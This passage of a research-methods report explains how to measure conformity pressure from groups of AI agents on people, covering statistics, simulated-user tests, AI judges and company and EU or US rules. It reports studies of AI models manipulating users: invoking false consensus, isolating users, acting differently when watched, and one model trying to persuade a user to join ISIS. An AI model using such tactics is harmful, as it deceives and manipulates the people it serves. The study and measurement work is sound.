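An average weight of advice can also hide what people did. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) point out that a typical average of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice 70 percent of the time and adopts it fully the other 30 percent. An earlier study they describe found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. In their own experiment, 89 people estimated proportions of coloured dots, and most did average their estimate with the machine's.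 Researchers should therefore plot the individual values as well as report the mean.

None of these measures records a change in confidence. Someone who agrees with the agents from the start can't switch to their answer, but may become much surer of a wrong one. Tsuchiya and Baba found that unanimous panels raised people's confidence and split panels lowered it, so it is worth taking a few extra seconds to collect a confidence rating before and after the advice.

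### One dataset with two verdicts

Reliance on correct advice and self-reliance often move in opposite directions. In the invented data below, each group disagreed with the AI 100 times, and the AI was right in half of those cases:

| | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 15 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Switch fraction | 40% | 70% |
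| Reliance on correct advice | 50% | 80% |
| Self-reliance | 70% | 40% |
| Correct final answers | 60% | 60% |

The three agents made people switch 30 percentage points more often whether the advice was good or bad, so people became more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers need to report both reliance on correct advice and self-reliance to see this, because the first alone shows only that three agents help people accept good corrections, and the second shows only that they make people abandon what they know.

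Their accuracy stayed the same only because the AI was right in exactly half of the disagreements. If it had been right in 80 of the 100, people's final answers would have been 54 percent correct with one agent and 72 percent with three. If it had been right in only 20, the figures would have been 66 and 48 percent.

Real data show the same conflict. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, people relied more on correct advice when panels were unanimous than when they were split, but their self-reliance was lower. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people accept more correct advice than lists of important features did, but also lowered self-reliance compared with no explanation.

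Researchers should therefore report both measures, along with how much more often people switch to right advice than to wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched 48 percent of the time when the AI was right and 34 percent when it was wrong. A single switch fraction would have hidden that they could partly tell right advice from wrong.

Both measures also use only part of the data, selected by people's first answers. People who expect help from three agents may put less effort into their first answers as the quiz goes on. The correct first answers that remain would then be on easier questions, or from more careful people, than those in the one-agent group. This is less of a concern if first answers are equally accurate in every condition. The share of wrong final answers on all critical trials is a safer main measure because it leaves no answers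 out.

### Separating compliance from acceptance

A person who changes their answer may not believe the new one. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, addressed this by collecting public and private answers from the same people. They found that compliance increased with the size of the majority.

Suppose that in the health quiz, people who began with the right answer are wrong on 30 percent of those questions when the agents can see their final answers, and on 12 percent when they answer again after the agents have left. People who never saw any agents are wrong on 5 percent both times. The agents' effect is 25 percentage points in public and 7 in private, which suggests 18 points of compliance and 7 of acceptance. Some of the 18 points may come from people who had forgotten the agents' reasons by the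 time they answered again, so 18 is an upper estimate of compliance.

An immediate retest can't show whether acceptance lasts. According to *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, earlier research found that conformity in ratings of facial attractiveness lasted up to three days but no longer than seven. In the paper's own experiment, people had 90 minutes of social learning with biased feedback, and their perception was still altered up to six weeks later. A quiz lasting a few minutes is more like the attractiveness ratings, so three days is a sensible delay before the retest. *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* also retested people's choices after three days.

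A delayed retest conflicts with immediate debriefing. If participants learn the right answers at the end of the session, a retest three days later mainly measures how well they remember the corrections. Researchers can postpone the debriefing if holding a false belief for a few days will do no harm, as with one about oranges. After the retest, they should send the right answers to everyone, including people who didn't come back. With children, it is better to skip the delayed retest.

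*Social Conformity in Autism* describes another kind of retest. Participants took a memory test after seeing answers that supposedly came from other people or from computer programs. Before a final test, the researchers told them that those answers had been random. If someone still gave the group's wrong answer, their memory had probably changed. People who returned to their original answer may have only been complying, or they may have believed the answers until they learned they were random. This method therefore detects changes that last after the answers are discredited, and will miss some private acceptance that was real at the time.

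### When yielding is sensible

People who switch to a wrong answer may still have made the best decision with the information they had. Mercier and Morin (2019) explain in *Majority rules* that a majority deserves more weight when it is larger and when its members are competent, honest and independent. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

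Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were right 64 percent of the time without help, and each adviser was right 70 percent of the time. Suppose three such advisers all disagree with the user on a question with two options. Either the advisers are right and the user is wrong, or the reverse. If everyone's errors are independent, the chances of these two outcomes are

advisers right, user wrong: 0.70³ × 0.36 = 0.123

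advisers wrong, user right: 0.30³ × 0.64 = 0.017

The advisers are therefore right in about 88 percent of such disagreements (0.123 ÷ (0.123 + 0.017)), so a user who wants to be right should switch.

If the advisers are copies that always agree, their three answers give no more information than one. The chances become 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.252 and 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.192, so the advisers are right in only about 57 percent of disagreements, the same as a single adviser.

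Most groups of AI agents fall somewhere in between. A simple model is that the advisers all give one shared answer with probability c and answer independently the rest of the time, which makes c the correlation between any two advisers' errors:

| Correlation between advisers' errors | Chance that three unanimous advisers are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.77 | 59% |
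| 1 | 57% |

The value of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting errors differ from wrong answers to two-option questions, so the comparison is rough, but the value suggests that agreement among three leading models is only slightly stronger evidence than one model's opinion.

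Studies of multiple-choice tests support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of four-option questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

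### Measuring excess conformity

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would with the same information. The same idea gives a measure of excess conformity:

excess conformity = observed shift − shift that a rational user would make

Suppose a user gives one of two options a 64 percent chance of being right and the other 36 percent. Three agents choose the second option, and the user raises its chance to 80 percent, a shift of 44 points. If the agents are copies, a rational user would have raised it to 57 percent, a shift of 21 points, so excess conformity is 23 points. If the agents are independent, a rational user would have raised it to 88 percent, so this user moved 8 points too little.

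Switches need a different calculation. Someone who cares only about being right should switch whether the advisers' answer has a 57 percent or an 88 percent chance of being right, so under a benchmark based only on average accuracy, they should switch every time. But people are surer of some answers than others. With three copies of one adviser that are each right 70 percent of the time, a rational user keeps any answer that has more than a 70 percent chance of being right. With three independent advisers of the same accuracy, the threshold rises to about 93 percent.

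For example, suppose a user disagrees with the advisers 100 times. The user's first answer has less than a 70 percent chance of being right in 60 of these cases, between 70 and 93 percent in 35, and more than 93 percent in 5. A rational user would switch 60 times if the advisers are copies and 95 times if they are independent. A user who switches 75 times in both situations has conformed too much to the copies and too little to the independent advisers. Many people are overconfident, so researchers need to calculate these chances from how often people are right at each level of confidence.

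The benchmark should also reflect what participants know. The agents in the health quiz are right on only 10 of 18 questions. If a participant is right 80 percent of the time, the agents will be right in about 24 percent of the cases where they and the participant disagree, so a participant who knew this would do better to ignore them. Because participants don't know this, researchers could set the benchmark by asking a separate group how accurate they expect the agents to be and whether they think the agents share a model.

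Excess conformity may reflect something other than social pressure: people may follow copies too readily because they mistake them for independent sources. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* explains that adults usually discount a majority when its members clearly share one source, but sometimes have an "illusion of consensus" and count the same evidence several times.

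People can also feel social pressure and still move less than they should. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, calculated the best possible use of advice on every trial for 89 people with seven artificial advisers. People gave their own judgments too much weight, even when told how accurate they and the adviser were. If someone like this moves 10 points without pressure and 18 with it, pressure has added 8 points, but excess conformity on a 21-point benchmark is negative both times. Excess conformity therefore can't replace the comparison between seen and unseen answers.

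### How many people to test

Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, with significance at the 5 percent level. For two groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers each group needs is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. To detect a rise in wrong answers from 10 to 15 percent, the calculation is

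7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

answers per group. If each person gives ten answers with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. Each group then needs about 1,900 answers, or 190 people.

Asking each person more questions helps at first, but soon makes little difference. The next table shows how many people each group needs to detect the same rise:

| Answers per person | Intraclass correlation 0.2 | Intraclass correlation 0.4 |
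|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 683 |
| 5 | 246 | 355 |
| 10 | 191 | 314 |
| 20 | 164 | 294 |
| 50 | 148 | 281 |

A correlation of 0.2 is a slightly optimistic assumption, since Franzen and Mader's data imply at least 0.2 and Asch's imply about 0.4. A small pilot study will not estimate the correlation precisely, so it is safer to plan for a value near the top of the plausible range.

The comparisons in the health quiz need very different numbers of people. Assuming the example results, eight critical questions per person, and a correlation of 0.2, detecting the 10-point effect of one agent would take about 75 people per group, the 6-point effect of agreement about 260, and the 4-point effect of being seen about 650.

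A team that can recruit 300 people per group should therefore plan to test agreement and treat the comparison of seen and unseen answers as exploratory. Song and colleagues had about 30 people per group, enough to detect only very large effects of this kind. Researchers should also recruit extra people to allow for dropouts, especially if they plan a delayed retest.

### Analysing repeated answers

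A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the effect of the agents while allowing for the fact that some people make more mistakes than others and some questions are harder than others. For a comparison of three agents with one, it has the form

log-odds of a wrong answer = a + b × (1 for three agents, 0 for one) + person + question

Here a sets the general error rate and b is the effect of agreement. To account for clustering, the "person" term adjusts separately for each participant and the "question" term for each question.

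Researchers should also let the effect of agreement differ between questions in the model, which they can do because every question appears in both conditions. Otherwise, two or three unusual questions could make the result look more general than it is. They can't estimate how the effect of agreement differs between people, because each person sees either one agent or three. But everyone who sees agents gets both right and wrong advice, so the model can let people differ in how they respond to each.

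*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* allowed effects to differ between people in this way. It used weight of advice as the outcome, so its models were linear rather than logistic.

The coefficient b is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers should also report the difference in percentage points. Without the person and question terms, a rise in wrong answers from 10 to 15 percent would give a b of 0.46, meaning the odds of a wrong answer are about 1.6 times as high. With those terms, b is usually somewhat larger, because it describes the change for one person on one question rather than the average change.

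As a check, researchers can calculate one error rate per person and compare the group averages with an ordinary t-test. If the two methods give very different results, something is probably wrong with the statistical model.

### Claiming that there is no effect

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the test was too small to find one. An equivalence test distinguishes these possibilities. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as 5 percentage points. They can then claim that any effect is smaller than this if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90 percent because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level.)

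Suppose a study has two groups of 191 people, each person gives ten answers, and the correlation is again 0.2. If the error rates are 10 and 11 percent, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1.7 to 3.7 points, so the researchers can rule out an effect of 5 points. If the rates are 10 and 13 percent, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points. That difference is not significant by the usual test, because the 95 percent interval includes zero, but an effect of more than 5 points remains possible, so the result is inconclusive.

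Ruling out a smaller effect requires a much larger study. If the true difference is zero and the error rate is 10 percent, a study needs about 175 people per group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 5-point effect, and about 1,080 per group for a 2-point effect. Researchers must choose the margin, meaning the size of effect they want to rule out, before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could pick whichever margin fits their interval.

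### Comparing age groups

To claim that agents influence teenagers more than adults, researchers need an interaction test, which measures whether the effect differs between the two groups. If agreement raises teenagers' errors from 10 to 15 percent and leaves adults' errors at 10 percent, the interaction is 5 − 0 = 5 percentage points. A significant effect in teenagers and a non-significant one in adults is not enough, as the 2018 robot experiment showed.

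The same test can show whether something helps people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice increased appropriate reliance overall and did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice. But the effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (P ≈ .4), and the paper warns against concluding from the first two results that explanations made people more discerning.

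Detecting an interaction takes a large sample because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four groups. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, detecting the interaction in the example with teenagers and adults would take about 350 people per group, or 1,400 in total, compared with about 380 to detect the effect in teenagers alone. If adults' errors also rose, but by half as much, each group would need nearly 1,500 people. Most studies of age will be too small for this, and their reports should state that the data can be used to estimate the effect at each age but not the difference between ages.

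The result can also depend on whether researchers use percentage points or odds, as it did in the 2018 experiment, so they should choose the scale in advance.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration, or publishing the plan before collecting data, matters here because the same answers can be scored in many ways. If a researcher tests five unrelated measures at the 5 percent level and none of them has a real effect, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will be significant. The researcher may then sincerely believe that the significant measure was always the most important one.

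For the health quiz, the plan should name one main comparison, such as wrong final answers on critical trials with three agents versus one, when the agents can't see the answers. It should also give the sample size, the rule for stopping recruitment, the reasons for excluding anyone, the model, and the margin for any equivalence test. Self-reliance, reliance on correct advice and excess conformity can be secondary measures, with their denominators stated.

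Researchers can still depart from a preregistered plan. Zonca and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments and listed every departure in a supplement, so readers can judge whether the changes affected the result.

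## Testing with simulated users instead of people

A trial with hundreds of people takes weeks to plan and run, and new AI models appear every month. Developers therefore often test a model on a simulated user, a second language model that plays a human participant. These tests are a reasonable way to find out what a model does in conversation, but a poor way to measure how far people would shift, because simulated users don't change their answers the way people do.

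### How the pipeline works

An automated version of the health quiz would have five steps:

1. **Persona.** A prompt tells the simulated user whom to play. Akbulut and colleagues wrote four personas that combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance to advice.
2. **First answer.** The simulated user answers the question before seeing any advice, or the prompt supplies an answer.
3. **Conversation.** The simulated user exchanges messages with the agents for a fixed number of turns.
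4. **Second answer.** The simulated user answers again. Researchers can also ask after every message to see when the answer changes.
5. **Scorer.** A program compares the two answers, or another language model reads the conversation and judges what the agents did.

The personas assigned to simulated users can predetermine the result. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, one persona has "a tendency to accept" advice, while another tends to resist it. If a test uses equal numbers of both, the average shift partly reflects that choice of proportions.

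The test also needs simulated users who answer twice without facing any disagreement, because language models sometimes change their answers anyway. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), agents changed 15 percent of their private answers after a discussion in which everyone had started with the same opinion.

### How language models respond to a majority

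Several studies have put language models in the position of Asch's participants. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked each of six models to vote on questions with no right answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a preference, listed other people who preferred the other option, and described the ballot as either secret or visible to the group.

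Four of the six models followed the others more often when the vote was visible. Five did so more often when told the vote would count in a performance review than when told it would not. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not react to either change, or even to being told that the others had seen the room.

Comparing visible and secret answers is the right test of normative influence, but these results show only that a sentence about being watched can change a model's output. The researchers ran each condition 120 times, but several models used settings that produce nearly the same output every time, so their runs are more like one repeated answer than 120 separate ones. Different wording might also give different results.

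Models also conform more to some groups than to others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models on nine tasks with right answers, including a text version of Asch's lines. Seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer. The labels placed them in the model's own group or another one, for example "Group Blue" or "Group Green". The table compares the results with those of a 1990 experiment on people by Abrams and colleagues, which Soffer and colleagues cite:

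| Wrong majority | People | Models answering at once | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The tasks differed, so conformity levels are not directly comparable. Group labels shift conformity in the same direction in models as in people, but by much less, and the differences are no longer significant when the models write out their reasoning first. Models also vary widely around the average. Without group labels, one small model conformed on 41 percent of trials, and none of the others exceeded 17 percent. A developer who used that model as the simulated user would get a very different result from one who used any of the others.

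### Agents that conform without believing

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports much higher rates. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy as a group, such as a ban on petrol leaf blowers. The prompts told 16 of them that they privately opposed it. Across eight models, 64 to 94 percent of these agents did not oppose the policy in public.

These agents' prompts also included a statement that others seemed to support the policy and an instruction to try to fit in. When YS removed both, the average rate across the models fell from 85 to 72 percent, so this wording explains only part of the result.

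The scoring may explain more of the measured conformity. A program looked for words such as "oppose" and "reasonable", and counted neutral statements as conformity. But some of the assigned opinions were mixed. In the leaf-blower scenario, the opponents think the goal is understandable but the timetable too fast. An agent could state exactly that opinion and still be scored as neutral, and therefore as conforming. Human raters agreed with the program on 82 percent of a sample and found more conformity than it did, but whether a mixed statement counts as conformity depends on the definition. A better test would apply the same scoring to what the agents said in private.

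### A fellow dissenter helps people more than models

Asch's participants conformed much less when they had a truthful partner, but language models often don't.

Baltaji and colleagues tested conformity with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now long out of date. Groups of five agents with different nationalities privately answered questions about international relations, debated them, and then privately answered again. Agents that had disagreed alone with the other four changed their answers 46 percent of the time, and agents with one ally against three did so 44 percent of the time.

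Some changes were not towards the group. Counting only changes that matched the group's final answer, the rates were about 41 percent for lone dissenters and 34 percent for those with an ally. Having an ally may have reduced conformity slightly, but far less than in Asch's experiment. The agents also argued with each other, so some changes may reflect persuasion.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Soffer and colleagues added an eighth participant who gave the correct answer. When this ally and the majority both belonged to the model's own group, conformity was 16.4 percent, compared with 16.7 percent without the ally. When the ally came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4 percent. In other studies that they review, correct answers from a few participants reduced conformity on visual tasks, but a single correct ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions.

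YS had one agent announce "serious concerns" halfway through the discussion and ask whether anyone else shared them. Open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48 percent of scenarios with GPT-4o, and in about a quarter or fewer with each of the other seven models. GPT-4o's share was higher (64 percent) when the dissenter mentioned private talks with several others who agreed, and lower (25 percent) when the dissenter cited a poll showing that 80 percent of the group opposed the policy.

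YS concludes that simulations make social norms look more stable than they are. This is plausible, but no human groups took part in the same discussions. The dissenter also spoke only after the agents had conformed in public, and Asch's participants, too, found it hard to stop conforming at that point. Even so, a developer should not use simulated users to decide whether adding a dissenting agent would protect people, because the simulation could easily miss a real benefit.

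### Simulated and human belief change on the same material

A model's own conformity is only indirect evidence of how well it can imitate a person. The best evidence comes from studies that give people and simulated users the same material.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain rated their agreement with statements on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person individually, using prompts that included the person's real first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

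The average gap between a person's final answer and the simulated one was 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. For five of the six models, the errors in each direction roughly cancelled out, so the average simulated answer was close to the average real one. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest difference between those averages (0.01 points) but the second-largest average gap for individuals (0.82).

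The simulated users changed their answers more often than people did, but usually by less. They also could not predict which comments a person would find convincing. The average rank correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. People disagreed so much about the comments that any prediction would have been difficult.

When the models had to invent people's first answers from the persona instead of being given the real ones, all six got the average final answer significantly wrong. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. Developers should therefore collect first answers from real people instead of writing more elaborate personas. They should also compare the simulation's error with the error from assuming that nobody changes their mind. That assumption may be hard to beat because people so often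 kept their first answer.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. In each pair, only one reply had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08 to 0.18. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33 percent. The same arguments would therefore look very persuasive if tested on one model and weak if tested on the other. Averaging several models is unlikely to solve this, because the models agreed with each other more than with people.

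The most serious problem for a conformity test is that simulated users can respond more to repetition than to arguments. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared arguments by GPT-5 with a program that only repeated that a statement was true or false. An ordinary simulated user moved about 8 points more on a 100-point scale in response to the repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved it by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments hardly moved it.

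Three agents giving the same answer without explanation are also repeating a claim without arguments, so a test with simulated users could find a large effect of agreement that wouldn't occur in people. The researchers did not test the repetition on people. People may also respond to it somewhat, but it is unlikely to persuade them more than good arguments do.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated user that keeps a network of related beliefs and updates it by fixed rules after each message. Repetition shifted its beliefs less than arguments did. An AI judge rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 points against 80), while ordinary simulated users scored about 64. But its predictions of real people's beliefs on one topic were off by an average of 14.3 points, compared with 14.5 for the ordinary versions. Human-like conversation is therefore weak evidence that a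 simulated user can predict what people will do.

### Scoring what the model does

The alternative is to ignore the simulated user's answers and score the tested model's conduct. For conformity pressure, these are the most useful things to count:

| Conduct | Example | What should not count |
|---|---|---|
| Invoking consensus | "Almost everyone your age has already switched" | An accurate answer to a question about what experts think |
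| Isolating the user | "Your friends don't understand this like I do" | A warning about a real scam |
| Attempting persuasion at all | Giving only reasons for one side | Arguments the user asked for |

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures a model's attempts to persuade, successful or not. The eval covers 600 topics in six categories, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The researchers prompt the tested model to persuade a user, simulated by a second model, to agree with a statement. The user's initial agreement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model reads the conversation and classifies whether the tested model's latest message tries to shape the user's beliefs or actions.

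The researchers left belief change out of the results because they doubted that simulated users could represent human thinking. They found that many leading models would try to persuade users on harmful topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, tried to persuade a user to join ISIS. The prompt tells the model to persuade, so the test measures whether a model refuses a harmful instruction, not how often it would apply pressure unprompted.

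The study by Akbulut and colleagues is the closest thing to a 2026 successor. It uses an AI judge to check for social conformity pressure and for attempts to make users doubt the people and institutions around them. The condition in which the model was not prompted to manipulate users comes closer to testing spontaneous behaviour.

The judge agreed with experts on 95 percent of clear cases but matched human raters on only 57 percent of a harder set. Even a good judge can produce a misleading rate when conformity pressure is rare. If 10 of 1,000 messages contain it, and the judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, it will flag about 59 messages, about 50 of them wrongly. People should therefore read the flagged messages before anyone reports a rate.

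Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated users, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of responses when the model was prompted to use them and 22.3 percent when it was not. Both rates were more than double those with real people, but in both settings the rate was higher when the model was prompted to manipulate.

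### Why an attempt is not an effect

A model's attempts to apply pressure can fail. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. But they show that counting attempts is a bad way to estimate influence.

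Agents can also shift a user's judgment without trying to, as when several of them make the same honest mistake. A judge that reads their messages one at a time will miss this, so an automated test of several agents also needs to count shared wrong answers.

### What to automate and what to test on people

Automated tests are best for screening models and comparing versions. A developer can run the old and new versions with the same questions, simulated users and judge, and check whether the new one invokes consensus or isolates users more often. If it does, the developer can fix the model or test it on people. Finding no increase is weaker evidence, because the judge may miss subtle pressure and the simulated users may not prompt it.

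Comparing how far each version shifts simulated users is riskier. Moore and colleagues ranked five leading models and the repetition program by how much they persuaded each of three kinds of simulated user. The program ranked first with one kind, second with another and last with the third. Developers who make such comparisons should use at least two kinds of simulated user and distrust any kind that repetition sways more than arguments do.

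Only human trials can show how many people would give up a correct answer, whether a dissenting agent would help them, or whether children respond differently from adults. Developers can't run a trial for every release, but they can check new simulated users against the first and final answers people gave in earlier trials. Pohl and colleagues have released their data for this purpose.

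## Which findings would justify intervention

A test can show that AI agents shift people's answers without showing that intervention is justified. Companies and governments have rules for deciding when an AI system's influence calls for action, but none of the main ones sets a threshold for conformity pressure, and several apply only to severe or significant harm. Developers who find a moderate effect therefore need their own criteria.

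### Company thresholds for persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set out procedures for handling dangerous capabilities and included persuasion among the risks to track. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would reach the highest level, "Critical", if it could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their interests. That level would have required evidence of extreme persuasiveness of any kind, and its definition does not mention conformity.

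In a February summary of its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion as a tracked risk, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it two months later. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

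Conformity pressure from AI agents would probably fail the last of those criteria, because mistaken beliefs usually spread gradually and people can correct many of them. That is a fair reason to treat it differently from a risk like help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz objects that society could not cope with a model at the Critical level, and that companies should track risks long before they become problems. The second point is stronger, because a company has time to respond to a slow risk only if it is measuring that risk.

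By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale.

Before releasing such a model, the company would have to add safeguards and prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It could take rival models into account, because another manipulative model adds less risk if an equally capable one with weaker safeguards is already public. The weakness of this reasoning is that if every developer follows it, none has to act first.

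Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and gives no effect size that would count as substantial. Its definition doesn't mention conformity either.

### The human studies behind Google DeepMind's threshold

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are an example of evidence for such a threshold. Their paper describes the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers compared the model with information cards given to a control group, covering public policies, investment funds and food supplements. Both the model and the cards favoured one side.

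The table below gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side. "Committed money" means that people gave up or risked some of their bonus, for example by donating it or investing it:

| Topic and outcome | Cards | Model not told to manipulate | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
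| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplements: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect on investments, the only task in which it significantly increased financial commitments. Without instructions to manipulate people, it roughly tripled the odds that they would change sides on investments compared with the cards (odds ratio 3.05, 95 percent confidence interval 2.33 to 3.98). On supplements, it did no better than the cards unless the researchers told it to manipulate people.

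These differences show how much more effective a conversation was than a short text on a card. Because the cards were also one-sided, the differences don't measure the model's total influence, and a comparison with people who saw neither would probably have produced larger effects.

The studies also can't show how much conformity pressure contributed, because Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the model used it but did not vary it separately. They define social conformity pressure as pushing someone to follow the norms of another person, a group or society. They also could not test for severe harm directly, because causing it would be unethical. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the amounts of money were small. Deciding whether a model has reached Google DeepMind's threshold therefore requires judging how far such results apply to dangerous situations.

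### European and American law

Two bans in the European Union's AI Act could apply to conformity pressure. They have been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

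Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A breach also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to make one.

Neither ban mentions conformity. Under non-binding European Commission guidelines, authorities don't have to show that a company intended to manipulate anyone or that the harm has already happened, but they do have to show a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. A randomised trial could provide good evidence that the technique changes behaviour, but it would provide little evidence that the change leads to harm if the questions were about a low-stakes topic such as vitamin C.

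A company that made one model pose as three independent advisers to sell a ruinous investment could well break the first ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers several agents that make the same mistake without being designed to mislead. The Commission considers that false answers may fall outside the ban on deception if the company has warned users about the system's limits, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and education. Incidental manipulative behaviour also falls outside the ban if the company has taken suitable precautions.

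The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a wider range of evidence. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns the most advanced models (drafting chairs' statement, artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and severe each risk is, and reduce any that are unacceptable. A good conformity experiment could inform that assessment, although conformity is not one of the four risks.

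American state laws on companion chatbots impose duties on companies without requiring evidence that the chatbots influence users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's law requires companies to periodically remind users of any age that they are not talking to a person. Both states also require procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. These duties depend on the type of product and, in some cases, the user's age, so the results of a conformity experiment would neither trigger nor remove them.

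### Criteria for acting on a result

Bans and decisions not to release a model are drastic, so it makes sense to reserve them for serious harm. Changing how an app displays its answers is a much less drastic step and should require less evidence. The criteria below therefore address whether a result justifies action and, if so, what kind.

To justify intervening against conformity pressure, a study must at least show that a group of agents shifts people's judgments more than one agent giving the same arguments. If three agents and one agent shift people equally, the developer may have a problem with persuasion or accuracy, but hiding two of the agents won't solve it. The estimate must also be precise enough to distinguish a trivial effect from one that matters.

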